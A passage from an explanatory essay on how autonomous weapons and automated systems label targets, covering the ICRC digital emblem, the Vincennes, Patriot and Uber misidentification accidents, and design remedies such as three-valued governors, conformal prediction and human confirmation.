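The most vulnerable part is the database, which a weapon may be unable to reach under jamming. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a person, but the same jamming could cut that connection. The designer must then decide what the weapon does when it cannot verify a code. If it holds fire, an enemy can protect anything with a false beacon and a jammer. If it attacks, real hospitals lose their protection whenever there is jamming. Holding fire seems better for a weapon that can wait and try again, which a missile in its last seconds of flight cannot do.

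Moving people are even harder to mark, because a medic cannot carry a radar beacon. Hinck and colleagues consider putting radio tags on all weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. This would give every soldier a reason to remove his tag, and it depends on each army labelling its own troops so that the enemy can identify them. Sparrow considers a related idea, "surrender beacons" carried by all military units, and doubts that it would entirely solve the problem.

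### The digital emblem

The ICRC is developing an emblem that anyone can authenticate, but it is for computers rather than buildings. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes it as a mark for digital assets, including the networks of hospitals and humanitarian organisations, that shows military hackers what they must spare. According to ICTjournal's *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques* (2026), the emblem creates no new legal protection.

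Authentication relies on a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. A state or other party to the conflict authorises a hospital to use the emblem, and the hospital attaches a signed emblem to its server's internet address. Before an operation, a military unit looks up the address and checks that the emblem is genuine and was issued for that server. No central body would control the system. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, say this matches the painted emblem, because each side's authorities decide when and where to display it.

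Fainchtein and colleagues, who are drafting the requirements for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, add two conditions. The hospital must be able to remove its emblem, because displaying one can attract attackers. Nobody should be able to detect a check for an emblem, because attackers would stop checking if it revealed them. In Hinck and colleagues' design, by contrast, the weapon's query could alert the building. They consider this a benefit, since people might have up to 30 seconds to get out, but it also gives armies a reason to refuse to use the system.

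A digital signature on an emblem proves who vouched for a server, but not that the server belongs to a hospital, because a state could sign an emblem for a military network. Unlike a painted cross, the false emblem would still be traceable to whoever authorised it.

Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that the ICRC presented a prototype digital emblem, developed with ETH Zurich, on 9 July 2026. Several national Red Cross societies have tried it, but testing and refinement will take several more years. The IETF group planned a last call for comments on its requirements by the end of November 2025, according to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, but the document was still a draft in June 2026. A technical report from the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is due in January 2028, according to ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law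 Emblems*. States would also have to write the emblem into law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol.

Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that in 1864 some people might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more attacks, but that the opposite proved true. It is unknown whether the same will hold online.

This does not yet help a drone recognize an ambulance, because the current design identifies things by internet domain name, and an ambulance or a field hospital's tent has none. Fainchtein and colleagues mention that later versions might use a chip attached to the object, which could work for an ambulance. A man who drops his rifle and raises his hands has no cryptographic key to sign with, so a machine can only judge his surrender by watching him.

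## Three misidentification accidents: Vincennes, Patriot and Uber

Wrong labels led to deaths in three well-documented cases where nobody set out to deceive the machines. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had labelled a fighter. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after labelling them as missiles. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian whom its software never labelled as a pedestrian. Investigators used recorded data from the cruiser and the car to work out, almost second by second, how those two labels arose and what acted on them.

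### USS Vincennes

USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers that can track many targets at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf after some of them had fired on its helicopter. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled trip to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that both airliners and fighters used. Seven minutes later, missiles from the Vincennes hit it at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board.

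The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led, compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sending only a civilian code. The crew misclassified it from largely correct data, believing it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

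#### A reply from the wrong aircraft

The mistake began with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship or battery sends a radio query and a device on the aircraft replies with a code in one of several modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, but both military and civilian aircraft can use Mode III. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit, and Airbus had never delivered a plane with Mode II.

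One operator labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as it flew out over the water. The identification supervisor then queried it from a separate console, which accepted replies only from a chosen distance and did not adjust that distance as the airliner moved. He set the distance to the airliner's position as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change it for almost 90 seconds, so the console was still picking up replies from the airfield after the airliner had gone.

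A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied in Mode II with the code 1100, which American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Such a reply would not normally travel so far, but that morning a layer of air near the sea surface was extending the range of radio signals. The supervisor thought the reply came from the airliner and reported a possible F-14. Another operator labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screen that the captain and his senior officers used.

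The ship's main computer matches each IFF reply to a particular aircraft, and it never recorded a Mode II reply for this one. After the shootdown, the ship sent its superiors an account that differed from its own tapes on almost every point:

| | The crew's account | The ship's data at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
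| IFF replies | Mode II 1100, Mode III 6675 | Mode III 6760 |

#### The aircraft that seemed to descend

The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose console showed the airliner climbing, began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the internal radio circuit was free and was reportedly yelling by the end.

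Fogarty's team could not fully explain this. The coordinator may have called out the distance, which was falling, and others may have taken it for the height, or he may have confused the two numbers on his display. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit. One operator remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's real height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

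The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats. The turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

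Several people could still have corrected the label. One officer jumped up and said "possible" commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats had a console that showed the climb, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, some of the crew read the civilian code and thought the aircraft was an airliner. The captain of the Sides judged that it was no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft.

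The airliner might also have answered the ship's radio warnings. The Vincennes sent them on military and civilian distress frequencies, addressing some to an "Iranian F-14" and others to an "unidentified aircraft". The pilot, busy climbing and dealing with two sets of air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. If he was, he would have had to work out that the warnings were for him.

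Past experience in the Gulf may have misled the crew too. In the previous month American ships there had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. An officer relying on those figures would conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was almost certainly military. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the region in one week, so the base rate depended on whether the officer considered only challenged aircraft or all aircraft in the region.

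#### Did the label matter?

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any of the errors was critical. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civilian codes and followed civilian routes, so neither the code nor the route proved that the aircraft was harmless.

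Crowe seems right about the time pressure, but his argument moves the fault to how the ship treats unidentified aircraft. If it treats them as hostile by default, an airliner gets no protection when the crew honestly reports "we don't know". That default is the opposite of the presumption of civilian status that Article 50 applies to people. Crowe also gives little weight to the airliner's climb, although Fogarty's team called height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

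The wrong account also reached the public. Crowe first announced that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

### The Patriot batteries

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries had no general air-defence role, but they could defend their own radars against anti-radiation missiles.

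On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber, ZG710, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's software labelled it an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, received no reply and launched a missile, which killed both men on board the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

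#### A category that was too wide

Patriot's software identified hostile missiles mainly by how they flew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its own airfield met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

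Tighter criteria would have put the battery's crew at risk, because the software might have missed a type of missile that nobody expected Iraq to have. Still, the designers had built a general-purpose system whose criteria in effect covered every enemy at once, and the people who deployed it to Iraq did not narrow those criteria.

#### What silence meant

The software also counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. There was a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the aircrew could use it only if they knew theirs was broken.

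The battery had sent its query in Mode 4, an encrypted military mode. It could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole transponder, a Mode 1 query might have gone unanswered too.

A missing reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is an enemy only if friendly aircraft almost always reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Friendly flights also outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by about 4,000 to 1.

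Suppose that 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply and that missiles never reply. Silence then multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 40. For the label to be 90% likely to be correct, the flight path would have to raise the odds another 360-fold. Even if every missile met the flight-path criteria, this would require that no more than about one friendly aircraft in 360 also met them. Very broad criteria are unlikely to be that selective.

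#### The crew's minute

The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it had no direct link to its headquarters, not that it fired automatically. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had a poor picture of what else was in the air. The inquiry thought they would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly with a better picture, even without an IFF reply.

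A person decided to fire, but the Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. This is an example of people's general tendency to rely too much on automation. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and engage early, and their training had focused on general threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

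Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". The crew broke no rule, because the rules allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile and their screen showed the aircraft as one.

#### The second shootdown

Days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and its public summary gives no step-by-step account of this case. The summary mentions one friendly aircraft labelled as an anti-radiation missile and another as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was the first, so the F/A-18 was presumably the second. In a third incident, an American fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile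 site. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the battery had been tracking the fighter by mistake.

In Patriot's defence, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles killed anyone. Automatic operation also had a purpose, because a crew would not have time to examine each target in a heavy missile attack.

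But the attack in Iraq was light and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. With some 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board thought there could have been millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. If each of two million such observations had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a launch, two shootdowns would be expected. Two is a tiny error rate across all sorties, but two of the 11 targets in these figures were friendly aircraft and the other nine were missiles.

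In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work on Patriot and other air-defence systems as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. According to the publisher's summary, Hawley blames a complex mix of human and machine failures. The loss of the Tornado fits this explanation well, since tighter criteria, a working IFF or a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace might each have prevented it.

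### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving software hit a woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. KPBS (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

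The car used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the "goal" it assigned to objects with that label and the positions where it had already detected the object. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along the lane.

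Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. "Other" objects had no goal, so it treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. These were the results:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
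| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Herzberg walked steadily across the road, and a line through the positions the sensors recorded would have pointed into the car's lane however the software classified her. Each time the software relabelled her, it was left with one position and a general assumption about bicycles or vehicles. A woman pushing a bicycle fits awkwardly into such categories, which is a mild case of open texture, but the software did not need the right category to predict her movement.

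#### The missing crosswalk

Labelling the woman a pedestrian might have saved her, but only if Uber's software had kept that label. The NTSB wrote that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software gave such pedestrians no goal. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross, provided it kept the label and went on measuring the person's speed.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car had room to stop. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact when its software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before hitting her. At that speed, and within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

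#### The second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than those limits allowed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company did this because false alarms would otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. The software did not warn her when the second began.

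If a collision was still avoidable afterwards, the car would brake up to its limit. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The emergency began 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, so the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The hold on braking was a dangerous choice, but it probably mattered less here than the lost positions. When the emergency began, the car was only about 22 metres from the pedestrian. By the same rough calculation, braking at that point, within Uber's limits, would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 35.

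#### The person and the spare system

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. In the three minutes before the crash, she had looked down 23 times towards where she kept her phone, which was streaming a television show through her account. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The street was lit and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

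Uber relied on the safety operator to handle the cases its software could not. Until the autumn before the crash, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person. It rarely checked the videos that would have shown whether operators were paying attention, and the NTSB blamed the weak supervision on the company's poor safety culture.

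The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with ideal sensors. With its braking system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

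### Where each label went wrong

| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado ZG710 | Elaine Herzberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sensors recorded | Correct height, course and civilian code | A real flight path, but no IFF reply | Her position from 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Wrong label | Iranian F-14 | Anti-radiation missile | Vehicle, other, bicycle |
| Main source of the error | People credited the airliner with another aircraft's reply | The category was too broad, and the IFF had failed | The label kept changing, and each change discarded her track |
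| What acted on it | The captain's judgement of a threat | The self-defence rule, applied by the crew | Routines for predicting paths and braking |
| Time for people to act | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | About 1 minute | About 5 seconds, with no alert until the last 0.2 |

Better radar or sharper cameras would have helped little in any of the three accidents. Only the Tornado case involved a serious failure of equipment meant to supply information, and even there the radar had tracked a real object on its real path. In the Vincennes case, the software matched the reply to the right aircraft, but a person matched it to the wrong one. Uber's software had the right positions but stopped using them.

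In all three cases, a definite assumption took the place of missing information. The Vincennes crew treated an unidentified aircraft as an enemy, Patriot's criteria counted a lack of response as a sign of a missile, and Uber's software treated an unknown object as stationary. Each assumption had a sensible purpose, such as protecting the crew or avoiding needless braking. But none of the three systems had a way to act cautiously while gathering more information about an unknown object.

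Arkin's governor does better on this point because it does not attack targets it cannot identify. Given the ship's own data, it would not have identified an F-14 and would have held fire on Flight 655. It would also have held fire on a real F-14 that sent no signals, which is the danger Crowe had in mind. If it had instead received the crew's label, "enemy fighter", an order to defend the ship against enemy fighters would have required it to fire.

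#### Rules that worked as written

The Tornado shootdown comes closest to an accident in which correct rule-following killed people because an input was false. The crew complied with their rules of engagement, and the rules worked as written. The inquiry still blamed the rules as well as the label, because they were not robust enough to stop a friendly aircraft from being labelled a missile and attacked.

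Uber's software also followed its design, and the car reported no sensor or system failures. But better routines could have saved Herzberg even with the same changing labels, because the positions were available, which counts against blaming the labels alone. The Vincennes is even weaker evidence for a claim about machines. Fogarty found that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement on the information he received, but those rules left the decision to his judgement, and people had supplied the false information.

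#### What the accidents can say about neural networks

Neither Aegis nor Patriot used a learned classifier. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, a task left to people. Patriot compared flight paths with criteria that people had programmed. The two military accidents are therefore not direct evidence about how often a neural network mislabels a vehicle, or whether it relies on the background or fails in a new town. Nobody can read a trained network's criteria the way an engineer could read Patriot's and see that they were too broad.

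Uber's car is a closer parallel because it sorted objects from sensor data into a fixed set of categories. But the NTSB's account concerns what the software did with its labels, and gives no error rate for the classifier or description of its training. The car was also on a mapped route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, with no enemy trying to confuse it. The lessons that carry over to autonomous weapons concern whether a system treats a doubtful label as certain, whether it keeps the information it had before a label changed, and how long anyone has to object.

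All three accidents are also known because people died, so they show how a wrong label can lead to a death but not how many wrong labels crews or software corrected in time.

#### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes accident, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF console's distance setting follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted radio warnings to include the aircraft's own Mode III code, so that a pilot would know the message was for him. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and the defence secretary had Crist's letter of censure to the captain's air-defence adviser withdrawn.

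*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. It also discusses the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. The article's argument gives reason to question the verdict that Aegis worked perfectly, since a screen that leaves out altitude and a console that keeps querying the wrong place without warning are also parts of a system's design.

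For Patriot, the Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safer return routes for aircraft, and software and training that would give operators more control. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that work on the inquiry's recommendations was under way.

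After the crash, Uber removed the one-second hold on braking, let the car brake hard even when it could only soften a collision, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a case its engineers already knew, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

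## Designs that make the rules depend less on uncertain labels

Patriot's and Uber's software replaced missing information with an assumption. Designers can instead make a governor hold fire, collect more sensor data or refer the decision to a person. Commanders can also deploy the weapon only where the difficult labels rarely matter. Each remedy prevents some wrongful attacks but still relies on a label, a measurement or a person's judgement.

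### Holding fire when information is missing

If the software fails to recognize a hospital, Arkin's published algorithm lets an attack go ahead, because it presumably treats any condition it has no evidence for as false. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. It works for an airline's passenger list, where anyone not listed has no seat, but is a poor fit for a battlefield, where a building can be a hospital even if the software has no record of it.

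The logician Stephen Kleene described a logic with a third value, "unknown". In it, "A and B" is true if both parts are true, false if either part is false, and unknown otherwise. A governor could use this logic and fire only when every prohibition is definitely false. Suppose the orders require attacks on enemy convoys and forbid firing at any target near a medical facility, and the system has correctly identified a convoy:

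| The system's search for hospitals | "Target near a medical facility" | Two-valued governor | Three-valued governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a hospital | True | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Covers the whole area and correctly finds none | False | Fires | Fires |
| Misses a hospital because smoke hides part of the area | Unknown | Fires | Holds fire |
| Covers the whole area but mistakes a hospital for an office block | False | Fires | Fires |

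The third value helps when the system has not looked, but it doesn't correct mistakes the system makes when it does look. Designers also have to decide how thorough a search must be before the software may record "false". The area to be searched depends on the weapon. By the figures in Arkin's report, the system would have to search more than a square kilometre for civilians before dropping a GBU-12 bomb, but only about half a tennis court before firing a Hellfire missile.

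Weapons designed this way would miss some chances to attack. An enemy could protect a convoy with smoke, and an army that kept losing targets this way might program its weapons to treat "unknown" as "false" after a minute or two, which would bring back the original problem.

### Letting the classifier abstain

A three-valued governor needs a classifier that can abstain. In selective classification, the classifier outputs a label only when its score passes a threshold. Engineers measure the share of images it labels and the share of those labels that are wrong. A stricter threshold usually lowers both.

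If engineers fix the threshold, then check 299 labels that pass it and find them all correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such labels is wrong, because a classifier with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 299 right. If the engineers find one mistake, they need to check 473 labels in total for the same confidence.

Another way to abstain is conformal prediction, which Scarbro and colleagues used to list their taxiing robot's possible positions. The basic method for labels works as follows:

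1. Engineers take n labelled images that the network did not train on. For each, they calculate a "strangeness", such as 1 minus the score the network gave the true label.
2. They sort these numbers and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will accept. Call it q.
3. For a new image, the software lists every label whose strangeness is no greater than q.

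The guarantee is:

P(the true label is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

If the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new image's strangeness is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest number, and the new image has at least a 95% chance of falling at or below it. This holds regardless of the network's quality, though a poor network produces long lists. A governor could then be designed to permit fire only if the list contained at least one label and every label on it was a lawful target.

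Engineers can stop the lists from always omitting a rare class, such as civilian buses, by calibrating each protected class separately. If they calibrate the bus class using only images of buses, at least 95% of buses will have "bus" on their lists, however rare buses are where the weapon operates.

Even so, 95% is a weak standard where most people are civilians. In the village with 990 civilians and 10 combatants, up to about 50 civilians could have lists that omit "civilian". Setting α to 0.1% would reduce that number to about one, but the method then needs images of at least 999 people known to be civilians. With fewer, every list includes "civilian" and the weapon never fires.

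The guarantee fails when conditions change. Lists of one label would have met a 95% target in the scenes Shaya's radar network was trained on. In the new scenes, the same lists would have been wrong more than three-quarters of the time, and the basic method does not detect this failure.

Sparrow argues that if we cannot trust a machine to make ethical judgements reliably, we cannot trust it to know when those judgements are unreliable. This seems too strong for labels, because engineers can independently measure how often a classifier errs at a given score, and some warning signs, such as an unfamiliar radar angle, are easy to check. His objection is more convincing for situations unlike any that the engineers tested.

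### Looking again before firing

When its confidence in a label falls below the threshold, Arkin's robot can try to get a better view. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that a robot has an advantage over a soldier here. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, but a robot needs no such plea, so it "can and should value civilian lives above" its own survival. They concede that an army might not build it that way.

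*Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) shows what a closer look might involve, using a flow chart for a robot that protects a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. The robot passes within small-arms range of every nearby vessel to photograph it, classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and waits for a person to confirm the result. If a person then approves warnings, the robot sends them by loudspeaker, flashing light, siren, smoke and radio. It watches from just outside small-arms range to see whether the boats retreat or attack.

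The warnings provide a new kind of evidence about whether a crew are pirates, because a fishing crew would probably leave. But warnings can fail, as the radio calls to Flight 655 did, and according to the diagram they may provoke the pirates.

Looking again takes time and puts the weapon at risk. A convoy travelling at 40 km/h covers about 670 metres in a minute, so the system would have to search a new stretch of road for hospitals and taxis. A person seen from above is about half a metre wide, or 9 pixels in an image at 5.6 centimetres per pixel. The detectors in the European test did worst on objects smaller than 32 pixels. To make a person appear that large, the drone would need a longer lens or would have to descend to a little over a quarter of its height. If each low pass carried a 10% risk of losing the drone, the risk over five passes would be about 41%. An army might accept that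 for a cheap quadcopter but not for a large aircraft.

As with repeated labels from video, another look helps only if it removes the cause of the error.

### Limiting targets, places and times

Commanders can avoid many difficult labels by choosing where the weapon goes. Sparrow endorses this approach to discrimination and finds it most plausible in anti-submarine warfare, where there are few civilian targets, and in air-to-air combat, attacks on air defences and fire against enemy artillery, where military systems are relatively easy to tell from civilian ones. Tanks and, to a lesser extent, warships also have distinctive shapes and radar and heat signatures. He concludes that the claim that autonomous weapons will never be able to make these distinctions "simply looks false".

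He also requires that the fighting take place in a distinct area and that victory there serve an important military objective, so that destroying any military object present would be justified. Restricting the area does little to help the weapon recognise soldiers who are hors de combat, because a wounded soldier looks much the same there as elsewhere.

Arkin and colleagues build such limits into the governor. Before the mission, people confirm the boundaries of each kill zone and the target classes, and the system must still confirm each target before it fires. The operator must read every obligation that authorises lethal force and tick a box to accept it. Whether a target is inside the zone is one of the easiest things for the software to get right, because it depends on position rather than appearance, but an enemy can cause errors by interfering with satellite navigation.

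It is much harder to know that the zone contains no civilians. Sparrow includes areas that civilians have had enough warning to leave, but calls this case more controversial. Suppose a town of 2,000 people receives a warning and 99% leave. The 20 who remain probably include people too old or ill to travel and their carers. They are still civilians, and staying after a warning does not make them lawful targets. If 20 enemy soldiers hold the town, half the people there are civilians.

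"No civilians here" is therefore also a label, usually based on aerial images, informants or an assumption about who would stay. An error in it affects every attack in the zone. It can also go out of date, for example when families come back at night to fetch food or feed animals, so permission to attack should expire quickly. The drones near Bakhmut relied entirely on a label of this kind.

Strict limits also exclude the cities and insurgencies where soldiers find it hardest to tell combatants from civilians. An army that wants help there will be under pressure to relax the limits.

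### Checking the mission before launch

At the Naval Postgraduate School, Don Brutzman and his colleagues have spent decades on a design that puts most of the ethical decisions in the orders. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a flow chart of goals, such as "search the area" or "track the merchant ship". Each goal can end in three ways: the robot succeeds, it fails permanently, or it recognises that continuing would break a constraint. The third outcome has its own next step, such as consulting a commander, separate from the one for ordinary failure. The three outcomes describe how a task ended, so none of them is equivalent to the truth value "unknown" in three-valued logic.

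The commander and the robot use the same orders, written in a structured language that people can read and software can run. A program translates the orders into a logical model of the goals each vehicle can carry out and the constraints it can identify. Software then checks that no path through the mission leads a vehicle to break a constraint and that at least one path might achieve the goals.

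*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by the arms manufacturer Raytheon, describes how the team chose flow charts after trying a more ambitious approach. The team's first underwater robot, Phoenix, reasoned about its mission in general-purpose logic, but they concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such missions correct. A later robot, Aries, moved between a finite number of states, so they could check every possible outcome.

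The 2020 report also describes a scenario in which enemy intruders board a protected hospital ship in harbour and plant transmitters that imitate an attacking warship. In one version, a swarm of defensive robots detects the signals and attacks the hospital ship at once. In the other, the robots must first classify the source as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and a person must confirm the result. The person refuses permission to attack, and the robots search for the intruders instead.

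This is a designed scenario, not a trial, and its outcome depends on the person recognising the deception. It still shows the value of a checkpoint before the attack. Without one, the rule "attack the source of the signals" would lead to a war crime even if the software worked correctly.

The proof still depends on accurate perception because the logical model takes as given whether a vehicle "can identify" a constraint. Someone enters this as true or false before the proof begins. If a robot that recognises a hospital ship 80% of the time is entered as able to identify it, the proof treats its recognition as perfect. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint.

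Their logic also shows a drawback of dropping the closed-world assumption. OWL, the language they use, does not treat unstated facts as false, so a rule meant to limit the model sometimes makes the software infer things nobody mentioned. For example, if a rule requires every mission to have a vehicle and the orders list none, the software may conclude that an unnamed vehicle exists instead of reporting the omission.

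The main advantage over Arkin's governor is that a commander can read the whole plan and refuse to approve it, which makes responsibility clearer. A plan with narrow goals and fixed checkpoints may also need fewer difficult labels.

### Asking a person to confirm the label

A confirmation step protects civilians only if the person sometimes disagrees with the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, may have affected Patriot's crews. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is good.

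#### How often people accept a wrong label

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks close to their own jobs.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from three features, such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds they then received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of cases, compared with 18% for members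 of the public of similar age and education who took the same test in 2022.

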